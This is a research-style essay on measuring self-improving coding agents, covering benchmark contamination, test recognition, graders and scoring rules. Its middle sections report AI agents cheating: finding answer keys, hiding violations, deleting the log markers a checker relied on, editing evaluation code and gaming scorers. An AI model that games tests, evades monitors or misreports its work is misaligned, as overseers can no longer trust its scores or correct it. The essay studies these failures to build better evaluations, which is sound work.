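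Flawed tests matter more as agents improve. Suppose no agent can pass the 82 flawed problems without inside knowledge. An agent that scores 40% fails 300 problems, so the flawed ones account for 27% of its failures. An agent that scores 80.9% fails about 95, and the flawed ones account for about 86%. The first agent could raise its score mostly by programming better, while the second could gain little except by matching details it was never told.

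### Passing from memory

An agent can match such details by remembering them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning identified roughly which later release of the software had introduced it. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. OpenAI doesn't show that memory explains all 31 solutions, but an agent that didn't remember the later release would have had to guess the parameter.

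To look for memorised solutions more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem and could adapt its questions to the answers. Another model judged how much each answer revealed, and OpenAI also checked for cases where GPT-5 had given the answer away. For some problems, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identifier.

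This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the material in training. But OpenAI doesn't report how many problems the models had memorised or how much this raised their scores. It therefore goes further than its published evidence when it concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure in training.

An agent can also get an answer without memorising it. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, distinguish exposure in training, retrieval during the test, and leakage through the harness. To show that exposure in training was possible, an auditor needs evidence that the problem and its solution were public and linked before the model's training cutoff. Retrieval requires a way to search, something in the prompt to search for, and an open route to the answer. To show leakage through the harness, the auditor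 has to find a version of the software that put answers or hidden test information where the agent or grader could use them.

Yang and colleagues examined nine combinations of benchmark and agent on a public leaderboard. They couldn't rule out leaks through any of the three channels for any combination, but they confirmed leaks in only four, all through the harness.

They also compared SWE-bench Verified problems with similar bug fixes from the same projects that were not in SWE-bench. Using only the bug report, two models had to name the files that needed changing, with up to three guesses. Across 100 matched pairs, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 71% of the benchmark problems and 61% of the others, a ten-point gap with a 95% confidence interval of −3 to +23 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 64% and 57%, and the interval for the gap also included zero.

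An earlier study by Liang and colleagues, cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), found accuracy of up to 76% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on outside files. The gap was smaller in the matched comparison, which might mean that easier or clearer reports caused part of the earlier gap, but the two studies used different samples and measures. The matched fixes were also public, so the models may have seen them too, which would hide some of the effect of memory.

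*Cross-Context Verification* proposes checking for memorisation by having a model solve the same problem in several separate sessions. Its answers should be the same each time if it memorised the solution, and vary if it works the problem out. The method could wrongly suggest memorisation when a bug has only one sensible repair.

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) combine a memory test with a check of each project's public history. They first give the model the beginnings of code snippets to complete, choosing snippets that recur in the project but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context. If a model that wasn't trained on the project would complete 10% of them exactly, it would have about a 1% chance of completing at least six out of 20, so six successes are good evidence that the model was trained on the project. They then check whether the benchmark's fix was still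 in the code when the model's training data ended. On three models with known training data, the method distinguished contaminated problems from clean ones with an AUC of about 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

After Wu and colleagues removed the contaminated problems, the top ten submissions' success rates on medium-difficulty problems fell by more than 20% of their original values, for example from 50% to below 40%. The fall shrank from 40% for models from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025. Some of the fall may have a cause other than memorization, because the method treats a problem as clean if later changes had removed its fix from the project, and code that programmers keep rewriting may be harder to repair.

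The small effect for recent models could be consistent with OpenAI's concern, although the two seem to conflict. A strong agent can solve most problems whether or not it has seen them, so memory has little effect on its average score. Memory could still determine whether an agent solves the few problems on which the best agents differ, especially those with flawed tests. Contamination may therefore matter most to developers comparing two strong versions whose scores are a few points apart.

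### New tools on the same problems

A browser can have the same effect as a memorised answer. Yang and colleagues ran 40 web searches for 20 SWE-bench problems. Seven searches led directly to information about the solution, and another 23 led to part of it.

The files the agent receives may also already contain the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped the SWE-bench Pro benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from projects' commit histories. If one version of the agent looks through the history and another doesn't, they can pass the same problem using quite different skills.

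Searching isn't necessarily cheating. A programmer who fixes a bug by finding an earlier discussion of it has done the job well, and users may be glad to have an agent that can do the same. But benchmark problems come from bugs that somebody has already fixed, so searching works better on the test than it would on a new bug.

The developers can reduce this difficulty with two comparisons. Running both versions without the browser would show whether the new version is better at diagnosis. Running the new version with and without the browser, on bugs with no published fix, would show what users gain from it. The developers can't use the original 100 reports for the second comparison if the fixes are online.

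### Recognising a test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had done this on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research. The model guessed that the questions came from a benchmark because they were unusually specific and combined many constraints. It worked out which benchmark it was, found the answer key and used it.

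Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, argue that this isn't contamination in the usual sense, because the model need not have seen the answers in training. It isn't dataset shift either, because the questions are the same. They measure the effect of the setting by the difference

$$\mathrm{ED}(x) = P_T(x) - P_D(x)$$

Here $P_T(x)$ is the expected score on problem $x$ when the setting resembles a test, and $P_D(x)$ is the expected score when it resembles ordinary use. If the old bug-fixing agent repairs 60% of bugs in both settings, and the new one repairs 80% when the setting resembles a test and 60% otherwise, the unchanged test shows a gain of 20 points even though the agent repairs no more bugs in ordinary use.

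Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score can't reveal such a difference. Suppose one agent always succeeds in test-like settings and never succeeds in ordinary ones, while another succeeds half the time in both. Both agents would average 50% on an evaluation that draws equally from the two settings. More runs would make the averages more precise but still wouldn't distinguish the agents.

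To measure the difference, the developers could present the same bugs once as a benchmark and once as reports in a company's normal queue. The same grader would have to judge both sets of repairs without being influenced by the setting. This comparison isn't possible for a task that exists only as a test.

An agent's ability to recognize a test can also change between versions. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A developer who searched the transcripts for such remarks could wrongly conclude that the newer model was worse at recognizing tests.

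Vishwarupe and colleagues also report that Anthropic, when reading models' internal states, found signs of test recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. This doesn't show that the model repaired more bugs when it recognised a test. There is better evidence that recognition affects misconduct. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert rule-breaking. Recognition can therefore distort tests of whether an agent behaves well, but the size of its effect on ordinary coding scores is still unclear.

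### Three time horizons from the same runs

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much a score can depend on what the grader does when an agent breaks the rules. METR ran the model on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, to get a better result. In some attempts, the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

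| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes from the scoring rule. At the 131-day doubling time METR had estimated for recent models, a 24-fold increase would take about 600 days of progress, or 20 months.

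Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and breaks the rules to pass the other four. It scores 30% if those four count as failures, 50% if they are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. A second agent that honestly solves four tasks and fails the other six scores 40% under all three rules, so it ranks above the first agent only when passes obtained by breaking the rules count as failures. The scoring rule has to be part of the metric, because the same attempts at the same tasks can produce different scores and rankings.

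Each rule also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent succeeds within the rules. This is probably what users want to know, but it can understate ability, because the agent may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the agent can get a pass by any means. Discarding attempts that involved cheating would fairly estimate honest ability if cheating were unrelated to difficulty. But if agents cheat more when a task is too hard for them, the remaining attempts will make them look better than they are. In METR's case, discarding also left no data on several informative long tasks.

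If the previous version never broke the rules, all three calculations would give it the same score, and its developers would have had no reason to choose between them. So an unchanged test can leave it unclear what counts as success once a new version behaves in a way the old one didn't. METR had a standard rule, which keeps developers or evaluators from picking whichever result they prefer, but the rule gives a reliable score only if someone can detect the cheating.

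Cheating is difficult to detect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't discuss it either. The institute used another model to look for violations and checked transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, but it acknowledges that the automated monitor may miss some. If a new version of an agent is better at hiding violations, its score can rise under the strict rule even if it solves no more tasks honestly.

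METR also thinks that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Clearer instructions might therefore bring the three estimates closer together. That would improve the evaluation, but the developers would have to run the old version of the agent again with the new instructions.

### Whether private, renewed and audited tests are enough

Defenders of fixed tests can reply that most of these are faults in particular tests. Developers can write original problems, keep them private, replace them when they leak, and have people check the graders. This reply is plausible for contamination, but the first attempt to replace SWE-bench Verified went badly.

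In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had checked it for contamination and found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems. The most common fault was tests that were too lenient, and in one case the tests required an incorrect repair. The author used Claude to analyse the problems, so the audit was not purely a human review.

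In May, Datacurve, the company behind the DeepSWE benchmark, published its own audit of the graders for DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and used a language model to judge the results. It reported that SWE-bench Pro's graders had a false-positive rate of 8% and a false-negative rate of 25%. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that they accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. DeepSWE's graders had error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve had an interest in finding fault with a rival benchmark, and its judge could also make mistakes.

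If VentureBeat's error rates applied equally to every agent, an agent that solved 60% of the tasks would score about 49%, and one that solved 80% would score about 62.5%. The 20-point gap would shrink to 13.5 points, but the agents would stay in the right order. A perfect agent would score 76%, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July, reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. So either the 30 tasks were unrepresentative or the error rates differ between agents. If the error rates differ, graders could rank two versions in the wrong order.

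OpenAI then audited the public tasks, found that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation after less than five months. An automated review with a final human judgement identified 200 broken tasks, while a separate team of engineers identified 249. The two reviews differed most on lenient tests, which were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the automated review. So an audit can miss the fault that lets a bad repair pass. Making the problems harder doesn't remove this fault. *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for 64.7% of SWE-bench Pro problems, about the same share as for SWE-bench Verified.

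Audits led to repairs. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes a corrected version of SWE-bench Pro that revises 102 tasks, 75 of them because their tests were too narrow. DeepSWE takes more precautions from the start. According to Epoch AI, its developers write each task from scratch and never add the solutions to the original projects. People write the graders, which check what the program does instead of how the agent wrote it, and the agents have no internet access. These measures address published fixes and narrow tests.

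Removing internet access, writing new problems and keeping tests private all have drawbacks. Without internet access, an agent can't look up the answers, but the test also leaves out the legitimate ways a browser would help with users' work. New problems may be easier or harder than the old ones, as METR found when it changed its task suite. Developers then have to rerun old versions or link the tests, and both methods have limits. Private tests are harder for outsiders to audit, which matters because outside auditors found serious faults in SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did.

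Keeping a test secret also does little to stop a model from recognising it, because the model may recognise its form without having seen the questions. Secrecy doesn't prevent cheating either. Most of METR's tasks were already private when GPT-5.6 Sol produced three incompatible estimates.

The reply therefore works best against memorised answers and can greatly reduce grading errors. It is much weaker against an agent that recognises tests or finds new ways to break their rules. The psychometric view is stronger on this question, because the same test can measure different abilities in two versions of an agent even when the test is unchanged. But the developers still need well-made tests to find out whether that has happened. If the bug-fixing agent's score rises from 60 to 80, they should read a sample of the new passes and run both versions on fresh bugs with the same tools.

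## Do gains on the measure add up to gains on the task?

A self-improvement loop may accept dozens of updates without anyone reading the new passes or trying the versions on fresh bugs. Its gate usually compares each candidate only with the version it would replace. People who trust a fixed outside test have reason to think this is enough, because if every accepted version scores higher than the one before, the last must score higher than the first.

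That is true of the scores, but on the ranking view the agent has become better at its task only if the test ranks the versions in the same order as the true objective would. A loop that tries hundreds of changes and keeps whatever scores well will probably find some versions that the two rank differently.

### A perfect score from missing evidence

A side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of working versions, provides a clear case. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that when the record of a run grew very long, the language model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one run it wrote that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any of them. The researchers had the system try to fix this fault and scored each new version on three SWE-bench problems.

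The agent's code added a marker to the log whenever the model really used a tool. A separate checker looked for these markers in the model's own text, where they would appear only if the model was imitating a tool call. On each problem, a version could earn 1 point for a log with no imitated tool calls and then up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model, so the highest possible average was 2.

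Over 150 rounds, one version reached 1.67 legitimately. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a tool call from the output if no tool had run. Another version scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had violated its instructions by removing the markers from the log, so the checker could not detect invented results, and the model could go on producing them as before.

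The researchers had hidden the checker's code from the agent while it rewrote itself, and they found that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. But the checker relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. Keeping a checker out of an agent's reach doesn't protect the score if the agent controls the evidence. A gate based on the score would have selected the version that gamed the test over the honest one. The system also favours high scorers as parents, so the version that gamed the test would have been more likely to pass on its code.

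According to *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026), harness tampering differs from cheating on a single task mainly because later versions of the agent inherit it. The self-improvement loop keeps changes to the harness, so tampering can persist and compound. The instruction to skip certificate checks spread through Hyperagents this way, though it began as a response to the tasks, not as an attempt to fool a grader.

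### How often measured gains are empty

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, measured how often agents improve on the measure without improving on the task. It covered thousands of runs with three leading models and five agent designs. The agents repeatedly revised a program to improve its results on public tests, and the researchers then checked the program on more realistic tasks that the agents couldn't see. Some agents were speeding up kernels, the small programs that do heavy calculations on graphics chips, and others were improving algorithms for contest problems.

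In 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the algorithmic ones, the program improved on the public tests but not on the real tasks. The share of such cases rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, but an agent can produce one without cheating, for example by tuning a program so closely to the public tests that it works no better elsewhere. Users get no benefit either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Prompting the agents to criticise their own work cut the rate of reward hacking by about 17 to 19 points in some of the kernel experiments. It did not consistently help on the contest problems, and in some settings it increased the rate.

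*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) gives a more detailed record from a single research system, in which language-model agents worked on 14 problems in fields such as quantum information, machine learning and astronomy. Of 104 recorded attempts, 39 scored higher than the solution they started from. In eight of those 39, some or all of the gain came from faults in a scorer that Ganesan later corrected.

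Agents exploited scorers four times, usually within a single round. One problem asked for the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. An agent got its parameter count down to one in two and a half minutes by writing four of the network's five weights into the program as constants, which the scorer didn't count. Another problem asked for signs of planets in measurements of starlight. The scorer put no cap on the credit for dips in brightness that occurred only once or twice, and an agent submitted 240 single dips and 39 pairs. In both cases the agents had described the loophole in their reports.

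The same system also produced a faulty score that nobody had tried to exploit. An agent wrote the scoring rule for a problem about sorting 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, but the rule gave higher scores to networks with more comparisons. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. Three automated checks missed the mistake because they tested whether the scorer identified valid networks, not whether it gave better ones higher scores. No agent submitted a larger network, so the error did no damage. In a loop that built each version on the last, every accepted "improvement" would have made the network worse.

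Ganesan's figures come from one operator and at most a few sessions per problem, and they concern solutions to problems rather than changes to the agent. The system can propose changes to its own harness, but its gate graded only one, which doubled the cost for a very small gain, and rejected it. The workshop study also covers agents that revised other programs, not themselves. Both are evidence about what happens when a loop optimises against a score, but neither measures how often an agent's changes to itself are empty.

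An agent can also change the code that calculates its score. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave three machine-learning tasks to agents based on two small open models and let the agents edit any file, including the evaluation program. The instructions asked only for a better score. Atinafu and Cohen ran 240 episodes per model under each of four sets of rules, and logged every edit and every attempt to read the test data.

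The agents edited the evaluation in half of the episodes. These edits compromised the reported score whenever the rules allowed them to count, but never when the researchers calculated the score from a clean copy. Using a clean copy added roughly 25% to 31% to the median running time. A scripted attack that also read the test answers during training succeeded every time unless the researchers both scored from a clean copy and blocked access to the answers.

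The 50% figure was the same for both models, and each model ran equally often with two agent designs, so one design may have edited the evaluation every time and the other never. Because each episode started afresh, the experiment also couldn't show whether tampering builds up over versions.

Some evidence comes from successive versions of a retrained model. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, reran SWE-bench Pro under stricter conditions that blocked routes to leaked answers. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than 1 point and Opus 4.8's by 14.1. If the stricter conditions are the fairer test, the ordinary conditions overstated the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 by more than 13 points. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but its own model, Composer 2.5, lost even more, 20.7 points. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites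 earlier experiments by Pan and others that fit this pattern. In those experiments, more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more effectively, and beyond a certain level of capability their true performance dropped sharply. A metric that is adequate for the first version of an agent may therefore be inadequate for much later versions.

### A run whose gains carried over

Empty gains are common in these experiments but not inevitable. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an agent for machine-learning research. The agent sees only a public score while it works on a problem. AIDE² then compares versions of the agent by a private score on data that none of them has seen. Every version gets the same budget, so none can win just by spending more.

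In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Seven acceptances are weak evidence by themselves, because the system would accept about four of 99 worthless rewrites by luck. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

The results on other benchmarks are more convincing. The final version beat the original on all four benchmarks not used for selection, and it matched or beat an agent the company's engineers developed over two years. It also gamed its score less often, although the loop had never selected for this. On a separate set of kernel problems, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent.

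The gains weren't steady, however. The version accepted at step 47 beat the final version on two of the four outside benchmarks, even though the final version had a higher private score. The later updates may have raised the private score while making the agent worse at some kinds of work, although the difference could also be noise. The researchers work for Weco AI, which develops the system, but their results are still good evidence that gains can carry over when the loop selects on data the agents can't see. They don't show that hidden data is enough in general, since the final version still gamed about a third of the kernel problems.

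### Why no automatic gate is always right

Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else, though better gates would help. They treat each agent as a program. Its true score is 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The gate is also a program, which reads the code of the current version and the candidate and always stops with a decision to accept or reject.

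Suppose that such a gate never made a mistake. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Take a current version, P, that always outputs 0. Its true score is 0, so a candidate is an improvement exactly when its own score is 1.
2. Write a candidate, Q, that runs the gate on the pair P and Q. For this Q needs a copy of its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that such a program exists.
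3. Make Q output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it.
4. If the gate accepts Q, then Q scores 0, and the gate has accepted something that isn't an improvement. If the gate rejects Q, then Q scores 1, and the gate has missed an improvement.

The gate is wrong in either case, so no perfect gate exists. The argument also works for much richer scores, as long as the score depends only on what a program does and some program scores higher than another. A gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals faces the same difficulty.

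Adding randomness doesn't help. Suppose a gate flipped coins and was right at least two thirds of the time on every pair of programs. Another program could try every possible sequence of coin flips, calculate the chance of acceptance, and accept whenever that chance was at least a half. That program would be a perfect non-random gate, which the proof rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes Q harder to write, but Q still exists, and an agent that sees enough of the gate's decisions may learn to predict them. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a program of this kind, but it doesn't show that human judgement is reliable either.

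Either of the two guarantees is easy to get alone. A gate can avoid every bad update by rejecting all updates, or keep every good one by accepting them all. The Gödel machine avoids bad updates in a more useful way, by requiring proof, but Moser and colleagues show that, for their score, any gate that requires proof misses infinitely many real improvements.

The theorem is about the worst case, and a bug-fixing agent is unlikely to contain a copy of its own gate. A more realistic version of Q is an agent that recognises when it is being tested and behaves differently in use. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all updates, but a particular gate may still work well on the updates it is used to check.

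A time limit restores both guarantees for a weaker score. A program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps, so the gate can run each candidate up to that limit and check its output. Q would have to run the gate, which takes longer than the limit, so Q runs out of time, scores 0, and is correctly rejected.

### Three approved updates that make the agent worse

The guarantees now apply to the time-limited score, which may differ from the true score. Moser and colleagues use this difference to construct a chain of updates in which the gate makes no mistakes about the time-limited score, but the agent gets worse at every step.

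In terms of the bug-fixing agent, suppose the test has six bugs and a limit of one hour for each. The original version can repair all six, but it takes two hours each time, so its score is 0. Each update makes one slow repair fast enough to count and causes the agent to fail on another bug:

| Version | Repairs within an hour | Slower repairs | Failures | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
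| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that uses the time-limited score accepts all three updates. Checking each bug for regressions wouldn't reveal any lost repairs, because the bugs the agent can no longer repair already counted as failures. The agent isn't trying to deceive anyone, and the test never changes.

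Whether this counts as a decline depends on the true objective. If users can't wait more than an hour, the time-limited score is the right one and the last version is the best. The decline is real if the developers set the limit only to keep testing cheap.

This loss can't continue forever, because the true score exceeds the time-limited one by the number of slow repairs, which falls from 6 to 4, 2 and 0. Once no slow repairs are left, any further gain in the time-limited score is also a gain in the true score. The decline could last much longer if the test left out something harder to use up, such as how easy the repaired code is to maintain.

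*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* cites a condition, defined by Skalse and others, that rules out such a decline. A metric is "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. If each update raises an unhackable metric, then no number of updates can lower the true reward, though they may all leave it unchanged. The one-hour test is not unhackable, because each of the three updates raises the score and lowers the number of bugs the agent can repair.

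### When guaranteed gains accumulate

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* contains a theorem that seems to point the other way. Let $J(A)$ be the average reward of agent version $A$ on its users' tasks. The original version is $A_0$, and $A_K$ is the version after $K$ rounds, some of which end in rejection. For each accepted update, the gate calculates a guaranteed gain $g_k$, as the Two-Gate rule does. Then, with probability at least $1-\beta$,

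$$J(A_K) - J(A_0) \ \ge \sum_{\text{accepted } k} g_k$$

Here $\beta$ is a limit on the combined chance of a serious measurement error in any round.

The proof starts from the total change, which is the sum of the changes in each round. A rejected candidate changes nothing, and an accepted one adds at least $g_k$ unless the measurements in that round were wrong. The chance of an error in at least one round is at most the sum of the chances of error in each round. This holds even if the rounds influence each other, as they do here because each version writes the next one.

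For example, suppose a loop tests 100 candidates and accepts 20, each with a guaranteed gain of one point. To be 95% sure of a total gain of at least 20 points, the developers can allow a 0.05% chance of error in each round. If they allowed the usual 5%, the chances would add up to more than 1 and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Under the paper's error bounds, the stricter standard requires only about 2.2 times as many test runs.

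The small size of each gain is a bigger problem. By the same bounds, estimating one success rate to within half a point at that level of confidence takes about 166,000 independent runs. Few developers could do that many runs for every candidate, so a long series of tiny certified gains is possible in theory but rarely practical. If the mix of users' tasks changes, the guaranteed gain also shrinks by the size of the change, so a shift in 1% of requests at each update could cancel every one-point gain.

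The theorem is compatible with the decline in the six-bug example because $J$ is the measured reward, which here is the time-limited score. That score rises by 1 in each of three updates and by 3 overall, as the theorem requires. The theorem does not constrain the true score unless the measured reward is close to it.

An appendix to the same paper connects the measured gain to the true gain. If the reward for every possible result is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, the true gain is at least the measured gain minus $2\varepsilon$, just as for a single update. The developers subtract $2\varepsilon$ once for the whole chain, however many updates it contains, so a long chain is no more dangerous than a short one if the reward really is this accurate. With a measured gain of 20 points and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 (2 points), the true gain is at least 16 points. Subtracting 4 points for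 each of 20 updates would have taken off 80 points, four times the measured gain.

In the six-bug example, a slow repair is worth 1 but scores 0, so $\varepsilon$ is 1. The measured gain is 3 out of 6, or 0.5, and the bound guarantees only that the true gain is at least −1.5. The gain can't be below −1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound gives no information.

A bound on every possible result is a very demanding condition. If a grader can only pass or fail a repair, and each repair either works or doesn't, a single possible mistake makes $\varepsilon$ equal to 1. Fortunately, the calculation needs less than this. Let $e$ be the amount by which a version's measured average exceeds its true average. Then

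$$\text{true gain} = \text{measured gain} - (e_{\text{last}} - e_{\text{original}})$$

Comparing two versions' scores cancels out an error that is the same for both, but not one that grows as the agent changes. Selecting versions by their scores tends to make the error grow. A grader that was accurate on the original version's repairs may be much less accurate on those of a version that has learned what the grader accepts. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiment, the checker worked properly until a version stopped writing the markers.

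### Comparing the last version with the first

Testing the latest version against the original, as well as against its immediate predecessor, can reveal losses that approving each update separately would miss. Suppose the bug-fixing agent goes through ten updates, and after each one it can repair four more bugs but can no longer repair two others. Its score rises from 60 to 80. Each comparison with the previous version shows only two regressions, which may seem acceptable. But all 20 lost repairs could come from the original 60, in which case the agent now fails on a third of the bugs it could originally repair.

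This comparison also guards against luck without requiring many attempts. If the success rate has really risen from 60% to 80%, about 86 attempts by each version on fresh bugs would usually be enough to detect the difference. Confirming 20 separate gains of one point would take far more. The developers would learn whether the whole series of updates had raised the score, though not which updates had helped.

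If this comparison uses the same metric, it will miss whatever the metric misses. In the six-bug example, the original version scores 0 and the last version scores 3 under the one-hour limit, so the agent seems to have improved. Under a three-hour limit, the original scores 6 and the last version scores 3. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a short limit for routine rounds and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. They leave open how quickly losses could build up if the agent adapted to the schedule of these checks.

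A longer time limit reveals only the losses that a short one hides. To find other problems that the measure misses, the developers need other evidence, such as people checking a sample of both versions' repairs without knowing which version wrote them. Suppose the checkers find that 57 of the original version's 60 passing repairs work, compared with 62 of the new version's 80, and that all the repairs the grader rejected are bad. Then the grader's error has grown from 3 points to 18, and the true gain is 5 points instead of 20.

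If such a check shows that the agent has become worse, the developers may want to go back to an earlier version. In the six-bug example, that would be the original, which can repair more bugs than any later version but has the lowest score, so a loop that stored only its highest-scoring version would have deleted it.

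## How a silent change in what counts as success can be detected

Comparing an agent's latest version with its original is informative only if the grader has stayed the same. Suppose a language model makes the final decision on whether each of the bug-fixing agent's repairs counts. While the agent's score rose from 60 to 80, the model's provider updated it, and nobody checked whether the update changed which repairs it accepts. The developers can still work out how much of the rise came from the grader if they kept the right records.

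### Recording what produced each score

The developers should store each score with the task statement, the test problems, the grader and the scoring rules, including how many attempts count and what happens to attempts that break the rules. They should also store a hash of each file, which is a short string computed from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if anyone edits the file. Comparing hashes takes little compute and detects accidental edits as well as deliberate ones.

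A matching hash shows only that the file is the same. The grading program may also depend on other software, or send each repair to a model on another company's servers. Atinafu and Cohen therefore also compared the score that each run reported with one calculated with a clean copy of the grader. The two scores differed in 11 of 240 control runs in which the agent had changed nothing. Atinafu and Cohen label such mismatches inconclusive unless there is other evidence of tampering, so a mismatch alone is only a reason to investigate.

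Developers can't hash a grading model that they reach over the internet, and its name doesn't identify everything that affects its verdicts. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, replacing the usual system prompt with a single line lowered Claude Opus 4.6's acceptance rate for papers from 82% to 57%, but left all 24 of Opus 5.5's ratings unchanged. The record therefore has to include the software and settings used to run the grader.

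Developers can also have the grader score a small fixed set of examples at regular intervals. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this with 12 essays in a study of 12 language models as essay graders. Partway through the study, one model refused all 12 requests because its provider had restricted access to it. A small change in scoring, unlike a refusal, could easily go unnoticed in a set of 12.

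### Scoring both versions with both graders

If the developers have kept the old agent's repairs and can still run the old grader, they can have each grader judge both sets of repairs:

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent's repairs | 60 | 72 |
| New agent's repairs | 63 | 80 |

Ordinary reports would contain only the 60 and the 80. The other two numbers make it possible to split the rise of 20 points:

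$$80-60 = \underbrace{(63-60)}_{\text{agent: }3} + \underbrace{(72-60)}_{\text{grader: }12} + \underbrace{(80-72-63+60)}_{\text{interaction: }5}$$

The new agent scores 3 points higher than the old agent under the old grader. Switching to the new grader adds 12 points to the old agent's score and 17 to the new agent's. The total increase is therefore 20 points, of which 3 come from the change of agent alone, 12 from the change of grader alone, and 5 appear only when both change.

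The agent's improvement is therefore 3 points by the old grader and 8 by the new one. Some analysts would divide the interaction equally and report 5.5 points for the agent and 14.5 for the grader, but that is only a convention. The interaction could mean that the new agent has learned to write bad repairs that the new grader accepts, or that the old grader wrongly rejected good repairs in an unfamiliar style and the new agent writes more of these.

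The four scores can't distinguish these explanations, so people have to read the repairs on which the graders disagree. There are at least 12 of these from the old agent and 17 from the new one. There may be more, because a net rise of 12 could be 15 newly accepted repairs minus 3 newly rejected ones. The readers shouldn't know which agent wrote a repair or which grader accepted it.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* used a similar exchange to find out why Opus 5.5 accepted 14% of 79 papers when Opus 4.6 had accepted 65%. The study removed every score and recommendation from both versions' critiques and had each version rate all the critiques without seeing the papers. On average, replacing Opus 4.6's critiques with Opus 5.5's lowered acceptance by 35 points, while replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5 as the rater raised it by 14. The remaining 30 points of the drop came from a difference between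 each version's original verdicts and its ratings of its own critiques.

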